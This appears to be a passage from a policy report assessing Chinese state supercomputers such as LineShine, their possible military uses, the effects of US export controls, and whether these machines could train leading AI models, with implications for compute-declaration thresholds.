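A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly calculates how much air, heat and momentum passes from each cell to its neighbours. A warhead code does much the same with metal and hot gas. The material data, geometry and time scale differ, but the processor performs the same sort of arithmetic, in a pattern programmers call a stencil. LineShine's engineers have written software that runs stencils up to 4.1 times as fast as compiler-optimised code.

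Drug discovery relies more on simulating atoms and testing huge numbers of candidate drugs in separate jobs. Weapons scientists also simulate atoms, to learn how a metal or an explosive crystal behaves under pressure. The left-hand column below lists jobs that Dongarra reports from LineShine. The military counterparts show what similar methods can do, but there is no evidence that anyone has run them on that machine.

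| Civilian job on LineShine | What the machine calculates | Military work that uses similar methods |
|---|---|---|
| Global weather and ocean forecasts with 1-kilometre cells | Fluid flow on a grid | Blast waves, the implosion of a warhead |
| Air flow around a whole aircraft, with 10 billion cells | Turbulence near a surface | Missiles, stealth aircraft |
| Earthquakes on a trillion-point grid | Waves travelling through rock | Ground shock from a bunker-busting bomb |
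| A magnetic material with 1.34 trillion atoms and spins | Forces between atoms | Metals and explosives under pressure |

Military and civilian jobs can look much alike to the operator. The scheduling software records the account, the number of nodes, the running time and perhaps the name of the program, which the user can choose. An inspector would learn more from the input files, but these can contain a weapons laboratory's or drug company's secrets. The account holder's identity is easier to check and much less sensitive, though a front company could hide it.

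The share of a centre's computing time spent on military work is a poor guide to its military importance. One percent of LineShine is about 227 nodes, with a peak of roughly 27 petaFLOP/s. A US weapons laboratory can run a small three-dimensional warhead simulation on a cluster of 100 ordinary servers, which has about 1/270 of that peak. A centre could truthfully report that 99 percent of its work was civilian and still be very useful to CAEP, even if CAEP kept its most secret codes on its own machines.

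### The alleged leak from Tianjin

In early 2026 a group calling itself FlamingChina offered for sale what it said were 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. If the data are genuine, they are the most direct public evidence of who uses any of the centres. The Tianjin centre has about 6,000 clients, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026), which draws on reporting by CNN.

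In *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, the newsletter NetAskari examined a few gigabytes of samples. Its writers describe themselves as cybersecurity enthusiasts, not weapons experts. They found reports, handbooks, radar data and simulations of how weapons damage particular targets and materials, with many documents from 2024 and 2025. One document, a 2025 test report on a bunker-busting weapon, was marked secret for ten years. It included models of bunkers, an aircraft carrier and a HIMARS rocket launcher, an American system that Taiwan has bought. Another set of files was labeled "stealth" and mentioned the X-47B, an American drone.

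The writers thought the samples were genuine but did not go through all of them. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told CNN that the contents were what he would expect from such a centre and reflected its wide range of customers. Cary was judging whether the contents were plausible, and a careful forger would try to make them so.

If the samples are real, defence organisations or their contractors recently used the Tianjin centre for work on conventional weapons. The samples are little evidence of how much of the centre's work is military, because a few gigabytes is less than a millionth of 10 petabytes and a seller would naturally choose the most exciting files to attract bidders. NetAskari does not mention any nuclear warhead simulation, so the samples it describes fit the wider suspicion of military use but do not support BIS's 2015 claim about nuclear explosive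 activities.

The claimed size of the theft is the weakest part of the story. Moving 10 petabytes in six months would take a steady 5 gigabits per second, and NetAskari doubted that such a flow could go unnoticed for long. It could not confirm the figure and suggested that the sellers might be exaggerating to raise the price. The malware archive Vx-underground was also sceptical. It had never come across the group's name, and it estimated that even the cheapest storage for so much data would cost about $43,000 a month. These objections cast much less doubt on the samples, which could have come from a far smaller theft.

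CNN asked China's science ministry and its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, about the claim. Neither had commented when PC Gamer published its article, and no confirmation from Beijing has come to light since.

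## What have the listings changed?

The listings stopped large sales of American processors like those that supplied the first Tianhe machines. They have not stopped small purchases through Chinese resellers, even by CAEP, which BIS listed in 1997. It is harder to judge whether they made China less open about its supercomputers. Its fastest machines disappeared from the public rankings as the listings accumulated, but most accounts of the reason are second-hand.

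### Intel's refused licence

In August 2014, six months before BIS listed NUDT, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for certain supercomputer projects of the server maker Inspur. Intel applied and was turned down, according to a company statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*. eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* identifies the projects as Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. BIS can require a licence from a single exporter by notifying it directly, so this restriction did not depend on the Entity List. The February 2015 listing made the requirement public and extended it to every other supplier.

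NUDT had been about to double the size of Tianhe-2. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015) describes an expansion to 110 petaFLOP/s during 2015, using more of the same Intel parts. TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* instead gives a target of 2016 and names the chip as Knights Landing, Intel's next Xeon Phi. Feldman (2017), in *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops*, also identifies Knights Landing as the original choice and calls NUDT's own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, "plan B".

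| | Tianhe-2, 2013 | Planned upgrade with Intel parts | Upgrade as announced, September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Xeon Phi (Knights Corner) | Xeon Phi (Knights Landing), by most accounts | Matrix-2000 |
| Peak per accelerator, 64-bit | 1.0 teraFLOP/s | About 3 teraFLOP/s | 2.46 teraFLOP/s |
| Peak of whole machine | 54.9 petaFLOP/s | About 110 petaFLOP/s | 95.0 petaFLOP/s |
| Target date | | 2015 or 2016 | November 2017 |

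Dongarra credited NUDT with designing and installing a replacement in about two years, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). But Lu Yutong had already presented most of the design at a conference in Frankfurt in 2015, only months after the listing, which is too soon for NUDT to have started the chip in response. WikiChip's *Matrix-2000* explains that NUDT was planning the chip before the ban and then accelerated the work. NUDT hoped to install it in 2016, but in September 2017 the upgrade was only a quarter complete. The ban therefore seems to have delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by one or two years and left the machine somewhat slower than planned.

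Tianhe-2A still needed American parts. It had 35,584 Intel CPUs, of a model from 2013, compared with 32,000 in the original Tianhe-2. The extra 3,584 may have come from leftover stock or resellers, since Intel could not supply the centre without a licence. Dongarra told HPCwire that NUDT claimed the Matrix-2000 was made in China but did not want the manufacturing process disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the university still relied on foreign factories.

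### Phytium loses its factory

Phytium shows what listing does to a company that designs chips but has no factory. Within days of its listing in April 2021, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had reportedly stopped taking its new orders, and Phytium had to supply customers from its stockpile, according to South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Chinese factories could not then produce comparable 7-nanometre chips in bulk. (The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller means newer.)

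Alchip, a Taiwanese firm that helped design Phytium's chips, halted shipments and production. Phytium had provided 39 percent of Alchip's revenue the year before and had assured it in writing that none of the products were for military use, Taipei Times (2021) reported. Alchip's shares lost a third of their value in four trading sessions. A day after announcing the halt, the company was still asking its American lawyers whether US export rules covered the products, according to a second Taipei Times (2021) report.

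Footnote 4, which brings many foreign-made chips under the licence rule, did not exist until October 2022. In 2021 a chip made in Taiwan fell under US rules only if it met narrower tests, and Alchip stopped supplying its listed customer without waiting to find out whether its chips did. Foreign suppliers with American customers or tools have good reason to stop early, so a listing can cut off more than it legally covers.

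Phytium survived its listing but had to redesign its whole product plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Phytium Launches 64-Core Server CPUs, Despite Spot on US Entity List*, which describes the company's first new processor in a couple of years. The article does not identify the chip's manufacturer. SMIC, the obvious Chinese candidate, would need an American licence to serve Phytium because it uses American technology. TrendForce (2024) reports that by December 2024 Phytium claimed to have sold more than 10 million processors, helped by Beijing's decision to keep American chips out of government computers. That total includes processors for everything from desktop machines to cloud servers, so it does not show that Phytium can make server chips as advanced as those it lost.

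### American chips in listed laboratories

The best evidence that listed bodies still get American chips comes from Chinese tenders. For *China's Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban*, Lin and Strumpf (2023) reviewed procurement documents for the Wall Street Journal and found that CAEP had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020 from resellers in China, mostly small companies. Many of the chips went to a CAEP laboratory that studies computational fluid dynamics, a field that includes modelling nuclear explosions. DatacenterDynamics and Tom's Hardware (*Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*) also reported the purchases, but both were summarising the Journal's review.

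Versions of the Xeon Gold processors and GeForce RTX graphics cards that CAEP bought were on sale on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and none of its purchases included chips launched in the previous two years. Nvidia told the Journal that the chips in CAEP's research were of a kind found in consumer products such as personal computers, and that no company could track where every PC ends up.

Consumer graphics cards are also slow at the 64-bit arithmetic that warhead codes need. One CAEP paper used a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, which has a 64-bit peak of about 0.35 teraFLOP/s, roughly a hundredth of an H100's. The most capable Nvidia chips the Journal identified were four V100s in a November 2020 tender, which together would have a lower 64-bit peak than a single H100.

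The same tender was for 60 Intel processors, enough for 30 servers at two per server. US weapons laboratories run their routine two-dimensional simulations on 4 to 32 servers. The tender doesn't show that CAEP used the computers for such simulations, but a laboratory can do useful weapons work with a purchase too small for any exporter to notice.

The Journal also found at least 34 CAEP papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven described research with applications to maintaining a nuclear stockpile. Six were about laser fusion, and the other had applications in fluid dynamics and explosion mechanics. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who reviewed them, said that laser fusion helps countries refine the codes they use to maintain warheads without testing. The papers are evidence of relevant physics research on American hardware,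 mostly at a small scale, but not of warhead design calculations.

In a 2017 paper, researchers at CAEP's institute in Beijing wrote about the role of Intel chips in Tianhe-2 and in nuclear reactor analysis. The paper suggests that the institute had some experience with the machine, and it is the closest public link between CAEP and a Tianhe computer. However, it concerns reactors rather than warheads, and it doesn't prove that the institute had access to Tianhe-2.

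Some of these sales may have broken no American law. The Journal noted that many US-designed chips are made abroad, which can put them outside the export rules, and BIS had not marked CAEP's entry with footnote 4. Selling a graphics card made in Taiwan to a buyer in Sichuan, for example, could be legal. Where a sale was illegal, BIS would have to trace it through several Chinese companies. Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce official, told the Journal that the rules are "insanely difficult to enforce" for transactions overseas.

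Two later investigations looked at a wider set of buyers. In *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, published in the New York Times in August 2024, Swanson and Fu worked with the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington nonprofit, and found that more than a dozen state-affiliated organisations had bought restricted AI chips. C4ADS (2024) searched over 100,000 procurement documents and counted 12 such organisations, some of them on the Entity List for supporting the military. The October 2022 rules barred these chips from China altogether, so the purchases are better evidence of evasion than CAEP's consumer cards. C4ADS also traced a possible route, in which a Vietnamese company appeared to import servers containing restricted chips from Taiwan and sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

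The largest deal in the New York Times investigation was a $103 million shipment of servers with more than 2,000 Nvidia chips, or about $50,000 per chip, servers included. A business owner described the deal and showed photographs and messages. The article does not connect the shipment with any state laboratory.

In July 2026 The Wire China, a news magazine on Chinese business, compared Nvidia's published directory of partners with Chinese procurement records. It found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply bodies on the Entity List or others tied to the military. The buyers included a unit of the People's Liberation Army and five of the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with close defence ties. NUDT is not one of the Seven Sons, so the finding about those universities does not add to what is known about NUDT's hardware.

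The Wire China cautioned that a procurement award identifies the winning bidder but does not show that anything was delivered. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or equivalents, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that anyone can join its partner network and that membership does not mean a company receives its products. The average contract was worth about $250,000, which would buy around five chips at the smugglers' price. A laboratory would need about 2,000 such contracts to get 10,000 chips, enough to train a large model.

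New companies make the records harder to interpret. Nettrix, the Sugon offshoot, was not listed until 2025. The Wire China found a possible similar case in Changkuai, a Beijing server firm that Nvidia names as a partner. Changkuai's website registration number belongs to Higon, which BIS listed along with Sugon, and the names of the three inventors on its patents also appear on patents filed by both Sugon and Nettrix. These links strongly suggest a connection, but they do not prove who controls Changkuai or that it has passed on any American chips.

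The procurement studies probably miss the most sensitive purchases. Chinese records sometimes conceal the buyer's name, which The Wire China takes as a sign of a sensitive state body, and a laboratory that wants to hide an order does not have to advertise it. These studies can show that American chips reach listed bodies, but not how many.

### China leaves the TOP500

China had 214 of the 500 systems on the TOP500 list in November 2020, nearly twice as many as the United States. It had 30 by June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 by November.

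Accounts disagree about when China withdrew from the TOP500. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* to about 2021, after the listings of Sugon and the Wuxi centre. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) and Maruccia's *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) both give 2023. They are probably describing different parts of a slow retreat. The upgraded Tianhe-2A joined the ranking in 2018, and China still had over 200 systems on it two years later, so 2017 is too early for a complete stop. The flagship machines were the first to be missing. In 2022 Dongarra said that the TOP500 had received no benchmark runs for OceanLight or Tianhe-3, according to South China Morning Post's *No sign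 of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*. Smaller systems dropped off as faster ones overtook them and few new Chinese systems replaced them.

Most specialists blame fear of sanctions for the halt in Chinese submissions to the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. At a supercomputing conference in Hamburg in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with names on the Entity List. According to Lockwood's *ISC'26 recap* (2026), the message was that the United States had turned the ranking into a "hitlist". In 2022, an unnamed scientist in China told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Dongarra has long said that Chinese researchers told him they were not permitted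 to submit, and in Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, he speculated that holding first place might prompt Washington to restrict more technology. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also blames the sanctions.

The "hitlist" idea explains China's caution better than it explains BIS's choices. The Jinan centre appeared in the TOP500 ranking in 2011 and the Wuxi centre in 2016, but BIS listed neither until 2021. It listed the Zhengzhou centre the same day, although Zhengzhou's machine was new and had no known TOP500 result. Many Chinese operators in the ranking, including internet companies, were never listed. The overlap that Lin showed would appear even without a hitlist if the TOP500 and the Entity List both tended to include China's biggest state computing centres.

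Operators also have reasons unrelated to sanctions for not submitting their machines to the ranking. A military university may not want its best machine measured, and some operators gain little from a ranking based on 64-bit arithmetic. Most of the American cloud companies with huge AI systems don't submit them either, according to Reuters. Similar choices by Chinese operators could explain part of the fall in China's total, but not the absence of OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which were built for science. China's own annual list of its 100 fastest computers also omits the exascale machines, according to insideHPC, so Beijing seems to be withholding the information and not just boycotting a foreign ranking.

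LineShine's appearance at the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026 partly fits the sanctions explanation. The Shenzhen centre had been on the Entity List for five years and its new machine used Chinese-designed chips, so it risked less by publishing. Dongarra told the New York Times he had heard on a visit to China that the machine had no government funding and that its designers therefore felt free to submit it. That is hard to reconcile with the machine being in a national centre that the science ministry set up. Lockwood heard no other sponsor named in Hamburg, but he did hear that the designers had to fight officials for permission to submit it.

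If both stories are true, the return reflects a dispute within China rather than a new policy. No other large Chinese system appeared on the November list, which supports that reading. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California suspects a different motive. He told Reuters that China hopes to convince the world that export controls are useless, but that the details of LineShine, including its lack of advanced AI chips, suggest otherwise.

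The loss of openness makes a compute declaration harder to check. If a centre had submitted results to the TOP500, outsiders could compare its declared system with a published processor count and measured speed. For most of the large Chinese machines built since 2018, they would have to start with scientific papers and estimates.

### Did the controls speed China up or slow it down?

The Register predicted in 2015 that cutting off Intel would lead Beijing to spend more on its own processors. It also quoted Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, who had argued against older limits on computer exports because they weakened the American industry his agency relied on. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian made a similar prediction in 2021, saying that sanctions would only strengthen China's determination to innovate independently.

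Lockwood thinks blacklisting the centres forced China to develop a supercomputing supply chain that is in many ways as good as anyone's. He infers from published speeds that LineShine's fast memory is an older type that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT may have begun shipping in 2025, and that its network needs only switches that Chinese companies can make. Sugon, also listed, took first place in a ranking of storage systems at the same conference. But LineShine's record run relied on open-source software, some of it derived from work the US government had funded. Export rules generally don't cover published software, so the listing could not have kept it from China.

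China was building its own processors before 2015, which weakens the argument that the listings caused it to do so. Tianhe-1A used some Chinese CPUs in 2010. TaihuLight, which used only Chinese chips, ranked first on the TOP500 list in June 2016, sixteen months after the first listings, at a centre that BIS had not listed. Processors take years to design, so that project must have started before the listings. For the listed institutions, the listings probably made an existing long-term ambition more urgent, as with the Matrix-2000.

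The strongest evidence that the controls slowed China comes from cases where a listed body lost a specific supplier. Tianhe-2 got its upgrade late, and Phytium lost its chip manufacturer and its product plans. At the time, a former employee of a Chinese supercomputer manufacturer told the South China Morning Post that China could make its own chips with Dutch machines and Japanese materials, "but it will take longer". Analysts quoted in VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* (2022) were split, and some expected the effect to be temporary.

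LineShine gives a rough idea of the remaining disadvantage in 64-bit work. It performs 52.1 billion operations per second per watt on HPL, against 60.9 billion for the US machine El Capitan. At El Capitan's efficiency it would need about 36 megawatts instead of 42, and a government can easily afford the extra six for a flagship machine. The gap is much wider in the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, where the later controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools are a more likely cause than the listing of any one centre. Swanson and Fu found that the bans introduced from 2022 had made AI development harder and more costly for China. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls SMIC's 7-nanometre phone chip a real breakthrough under those controls, though short of the world's best.

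The size of the gap between China's chip factories and the industry leaders is disputed. The American Affairs article *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* cites estimates, based on dismantled chips, that SMIC is only three years behind TSMC, but warns that such figures can mislead and that the industry is becoming harder to study from outside.

China's own policy now makes the effect of the listings harder to measure. Beijing keeps American processors out of government computers and, according to The Wire China, has blocked its companies from importing Nvidia's H200, a chip that Washington now allows licensed Chinese customers to buy. If a state computing centre installs only Chinese chips in 2026, the reason may be that BIS would refuse a licence or that its own government would refuse permission.

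## Could these machines train a leading AI model?

These machines probably could not train a leading AI model in any useful time. The fastest listed system with published results is LineShine, the Shenzhen centre's machine. Going by its best low-precision benchmark score, it would need about two years to train a model on the scale of the largest ones of 2025. At the speed researchers have reached while training a model on it, the job would take about ten years.

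### How long a run would take

LineShine scored 7.92 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 146 days. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That run would take LineShine about two years. Developers seldom publish their totals, and the leading models of late 2026 may well have needed more computing.

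Supercomputers run slower when training AI models than they do on benchmarks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement of real training on LineShine in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*. They trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model that compresses satellite images, using 16-bit numbers and 40,960 of the machine's 45,360 processors. They sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s, 15.7 percent of those processors' 16-bit peak.

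| Assumed speed | exaFLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPL-MxP score | 7.92 | 15 days | 146 days | 2.0 years |
| 40% of 16-bit peak | 4.4 | 26 days | 264 days | 3.6 years |
| Measured in training | 1.54 | 75 days | 2.1 years | 10.3 years |

The middle row is an optimistic guess at what mature software might achieve. Dongarra reports that LineShine's libraries can use more than 40 percent of its matrix units' capacity on some calculations. Using the whole machine would shorten the times in the bottom row by about a tenth.

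The EU's presumption of systemic risk begins at the 10^25 column, a total LineShine could reach in about eleven weeks at its measured speed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in December 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. If those chips ran at a third of their 16-bit peak, the run used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which LineShine could match in about 25 days.

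### Why a benchmark speed is not a training speed

HPL-MxP consists almost entirely of multiplying large blocks of numbers. Doubling the number of equations multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four, so on a big enough problem the processors spend little time waiting for data. Training a language model involves many shorter calculations, between which the processors have to fetch parameters, rearrange data and exchange results.

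Memory is the most obvious constraint. Each LX2 processor has eight clusters of cores, each with only 4 gigabytes of fast memory nearby. Zhang and colleagues measured 450 gigabytes per second when a cluster read its own fast memory and 45 when it read from the other processor in the same server. Programmers therefore have to keep data next to the cores that need it, which gets harder as models grow. The satellite model's parameters take up about 13 gigabytes in 16-bit form and would fit in one processor's fast memory. A trillion-parameter model's parameters take up 2 terabytes, enough to fill the fast memory of 63 LX2s or 25 H100s. Training needs several times more space for working data.

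When a model is split across many processors, they must exchange results at every layer, so the network matters more. A LineShine server can send 1.6 terabits per second, but the network has less capacity between distant servers. Dongarra gives a capacity of at least 3.5 petabits per second between the two halves of the machine, about a fifth of what half the servers could send at once. Lockwood infers a reduction of nearly eight to one from a diagram shown in Hamburg. He suggests that the designers were saving money on optical parts and perhaps avoiding foreign ones. The network does have one advantage for training. According to *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on simulating a human brain with LineShine, the network hardware sits inside the processor package and can read both kinds of memory directly.

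Training the satellite model put fairly light demands on this network. Zhang's group processed 252 million tokens (the small pieces of data a model reads) before each update of the parameters. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, used about 12.5 million tokens per update in MegaScale, its system for training language models. Larger batches let processors work longer between the exchanges that update the parameters, so the 15.7 percent figure may overstate how well LineShine would train large language models.

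Software accounts for much of the rest. AI frameworks are designed for graphics chips, on which starting each calculation takes little time compared with the calculation itself. On ordinary processors, starting calculations can take up a noticeable share of the time. Lockwood notes that users of PyTorch, the most common framework, need a special runtime on LineShine to replace features that the standard version provides only for Nvidia chips. He also writes that the machine has no 8-bit support. Dongarra lists a speed for 8-bit integers, so Lockwood probably means 8-bit floating-point numbers, which DeepSeek used for much of V3's training.

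Compared with other systems, 15.7 percent is not especially low. In a table that Zhang's group compiled, MegaScale reached 55 percent of peak on 12,288 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020, but another team reached only 23 percent on 6,144 H100s. A climate model on 65,536 AMD chips reached about 16 percent. A small cosmology model reached about 2 percent on the processor used in Fugaku, Japan's all-CPU machine. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the centre that runs Fugaku, said in DatacenterDynamics' *The role of state supercomputers* that the machine was much faster than 25,000 A100s in scientific work but slower on AI programs.

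Better software could therefore make LineShine much faster. But even at 40 percent of peak speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than three and a half years and leave no capacity for other users.

### LineShine in H100s, and in megawatts

The number of H100s that LineShine is equivalent to depends on the measure used. The table uses all 45,360 of the machine's processors and Nvidia's published figures for the H100. The last row assumes that the satellite model's efficiency would hold across the whole machine and that an H100 trains at a third of its peak 16-bit speed.

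| Measure | LineShine | One H100 | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit peak speed | 2.74 exaFLOP/s | 34 teraFLOP/s | 80,000 |
| Speed of fast memory | 181 petabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second | 54,000 |
| Size of fast memory | 1.45 petabytes | 80 gigabytes | 18,000 |
| 16-bit peak speed | 10.9 exaFLOP/s | 990 teraFLOP/s | 11,000 |
| Training speed | 1.7 exaFLOP/s | 330 teraFLOP/s | 5,200 |

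Peak 16-bit performance is the fairest basis for a compute declaration, because it depends only on the hardware and anyone can calculate it from a chip count. By that measure, LineShine equals about 11,000 H100s. Its sustained training speed of 1.54 exaFLOP/s is a useful check on what it can do today. That is close to the 1.42 exaFLOP/s sustained by the 6,144 H100s in Zhang's table, while ByteDance's 12,288 older A100s sustained 2.17.

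LineShine uses much more power than H100s would need for the same AI computing. It drew 42 megawatts during its HPL run. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, 11,000 H100s would draw about 15 megawatts, and the 5,200 that match LineShine in training would draw about 7. Lockwood sees LineShine as a physics simulation machine that someone in China thought worth hundreds of millions in the middle of an AI boom. Zhang's group and Dongarra both describe it as a combined scientific and AI system. The hardware favours Lockwood's reading. On TOP500 (2026)'s mixed-precision list, LineShine ranked behind Aurora and Frontier, older American machines with less than two-thirds of its double-precision speed.

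Commercial AI sites are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* gives a theoretical peak of 497.9 exaFLOP/s for Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, but cites no source. If the figure is right and refers to 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus has the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, or 45 LineShines. That many H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, although newer chips would need less. Even at 15 percent of peak, the site could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 77 days.

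The largest Chinese system for comparison is Sugon's Dawning 8000. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the country's first domestically produced AI supercluster of 100,000 cards. If each card had half the 16-bit speed of an H100 and drew the same power, the cluster would be equal to about 50,000 H100s and need about 140 megawatts. Both assumptions are guesses. Sugon says no model has yet used all the cards.

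A secret site would need roughly 35,000 H100s, running at a third of their peak and drawing about 49 megawatts, to train a leading model with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the same time would need about 175,000 chips and 245 megawatts. The CAEP purchases that appear in Chinese tenders are far smaller than this.

### What researchers have trained so far

Most published AI work on Chinese supercomputers consists of scaling tests, in which engineers run a model just long enough to measure its speed on more and more processors. Training a useful model takes weeks or months, and the run has to survive the failures that are routine in a machine with tens of thousands of processors. A good scaling result is therefore weak evidence that the operators could complete a full training run.

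The best-known example is *BaGuaLu* (2022), by a team from Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions. The paper reports training a model with 14.5 trillion parameters on OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight at Wuxi, at over 1 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision. It also shows that a model with 174 trillion parameters would fit on the machine. These were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the parameter counts greatly overstate the computation involved. The project is not known to have produced a finished model of either size. At 1 exaFLOP/s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than three years.

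There is less evidence from the Tianhe machines. In 2023 the Tianjin centre announced a Chinese-language model called Tianhe Tianyuan, but there is no known technical account of its size, precision and training time.

The satellite model is the largest documented training job on LineShine. The researchers emphasize their training speed, at which one update of the model took about six seconds. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes another job, which trained neural networks to predict the forces between atoms. No published account of a language model trained from scratch on LineShine is known, but one may yet appear, since researchers have had the machine for only about a year.

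The interatomic-potentials team also used a second machine, called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 servers with eight accelerators each, for a total of 45,056. Based on the team's description, its main processors might be server chips from Higon, the Sugon affiliate on the Entity List. If each accelerator were as fast as an H100, the machine would have about four times LineShine's 16-bit peak and would be a much better candidate for training a language model, but Chinese accelerators are probably slower.

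### What smaller jobs are worth

Military users such as CAEP could adapt a downloaded model instead of training their own. At the efficiency Zhang's group measured, one percent of LineShine could adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to a billion tokens of technical text in about seven hours.

LineShine may be better suited to running finished models in bulk than to training them, because running them depends heavily on memory speed, and LineShine's is equal to that of about 54,000 H100s. A 70-billion-parameter model does roughly 1.4 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. At the measured training efficiency, one percent of LineShine could produce up to 9.5 billion tokens a day. The real output would probably be lower, but a tenth of that figure would still be enough to translate or summarise intercepted messages on a very large scale. The machine already runs large models, according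 to a Shenzhen computing official cited in Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026). He did not identify the models or the users.

Specialised models need far less computing than general ones, and some could be useful to armed forces. The satellite model, for example, is meant to shrink images by a factor of 100 to 10,000, which would appeal to anyone with reconnaissance satellites and limited radio links. It would be less useful to an intelligence analyst, because it fills in missing detail from decades of past images and so is most likely to be wrong about something new, such as a missile launcher that was not there last month. There is no evidence that the authors had a military purpose.

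A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP per training run would miss all of these jobs. Negotiators who care mainly about the most capable general models could accept that. If they also want to limit military uses of AI, they would need to look at who uses the machines, because the jobs are too small to stand out.

### How much of China's AI computing power is this?

China had 2,592 exaFLOP/s of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of September 2026, according to an industry ministry official quoted in *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026). That was 146 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 exaFLOP/s in 2025. The official did not specify the numerical precision, but if the total refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.6 million H100s.

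The table below compares the known machines with that total, using assumptions that deliberately favour the supercomputers. One is that Wuxi, Guangzhou and Tianjin each have a machine as fast as LineShine, although published estimates for Wuxi and Guangzhou are lower. The other is that the newer Intelligent Supercomputer belongs with the state centres.

| Machines | 16-bit peak, exaFLOP/s | Share of China's 2026 total |
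|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 10.9 | 0.4% |
| Wuxi, Guangzhou and Tianjin, each as fast as LineShine | 32.8 | 1.3% |
| TaihuLight, Tianhe-2A and the Changsha and Zhengzhou systems, at four times their 64-bit peak | 2.1 | 0.1% |
| China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, with accelerators as fast as H100s | 44.6 | 1.7% |
| Total | 90.4 | 3.5% |

The seven listed centres therefore probably hold less than 2 percent of China's AI computing power, or under 4 percent with the second exascale machine included. The same machines would have made up about 9 percent of the 2025 total. Their share is shrinking because companies and local governments are adding AI chips so quickly. Over the year to September, China added 16-bit computing speed equal to one LineShine about every two and a half days.

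The numerical precision behind the ministry's total is unknown, but LineShine's share would be small either way, at about 0.2 percent if officials counted 32-bit speed and about 1.5 percent if they counted 8-bit operations. The total may also include idle chips, which would make the centres' share of the computing in use somewhat larger.

The table omits CAEP and NUDT because nobody outside them knows how many chips either has. Every 26,000 secret H100s would add about one percentage point. The table also omits the Sugon cluster in Zhengzhou that serves the national computing marketplace. Its 60,000 cards would add a little over one percentage point if each were half as fast as an H100.

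The Chinese state as a whole must hold a larger share, since state-owned telecoms companies and city governments also run AI data centres. No known source breaks down the ministry's total by owner, so the size of that share is unknown.

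## Which Chinese state compute would a declaration need to cover?

That depends mostly on the size threshold negotiators choose. At the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, LineShine is the only known machine at a listed institution that would have to be declared. At 16 H100s, the lowest threshold in any of the proposals below, nearly every Chinese supercomputer would have to be declared, along with a great many commercial data centres. Neither threshold matches the Entity List, which names organisations rather than machines and probably omits some of the largest state-backed AI systems.

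### Chips, FLOP, power or operator

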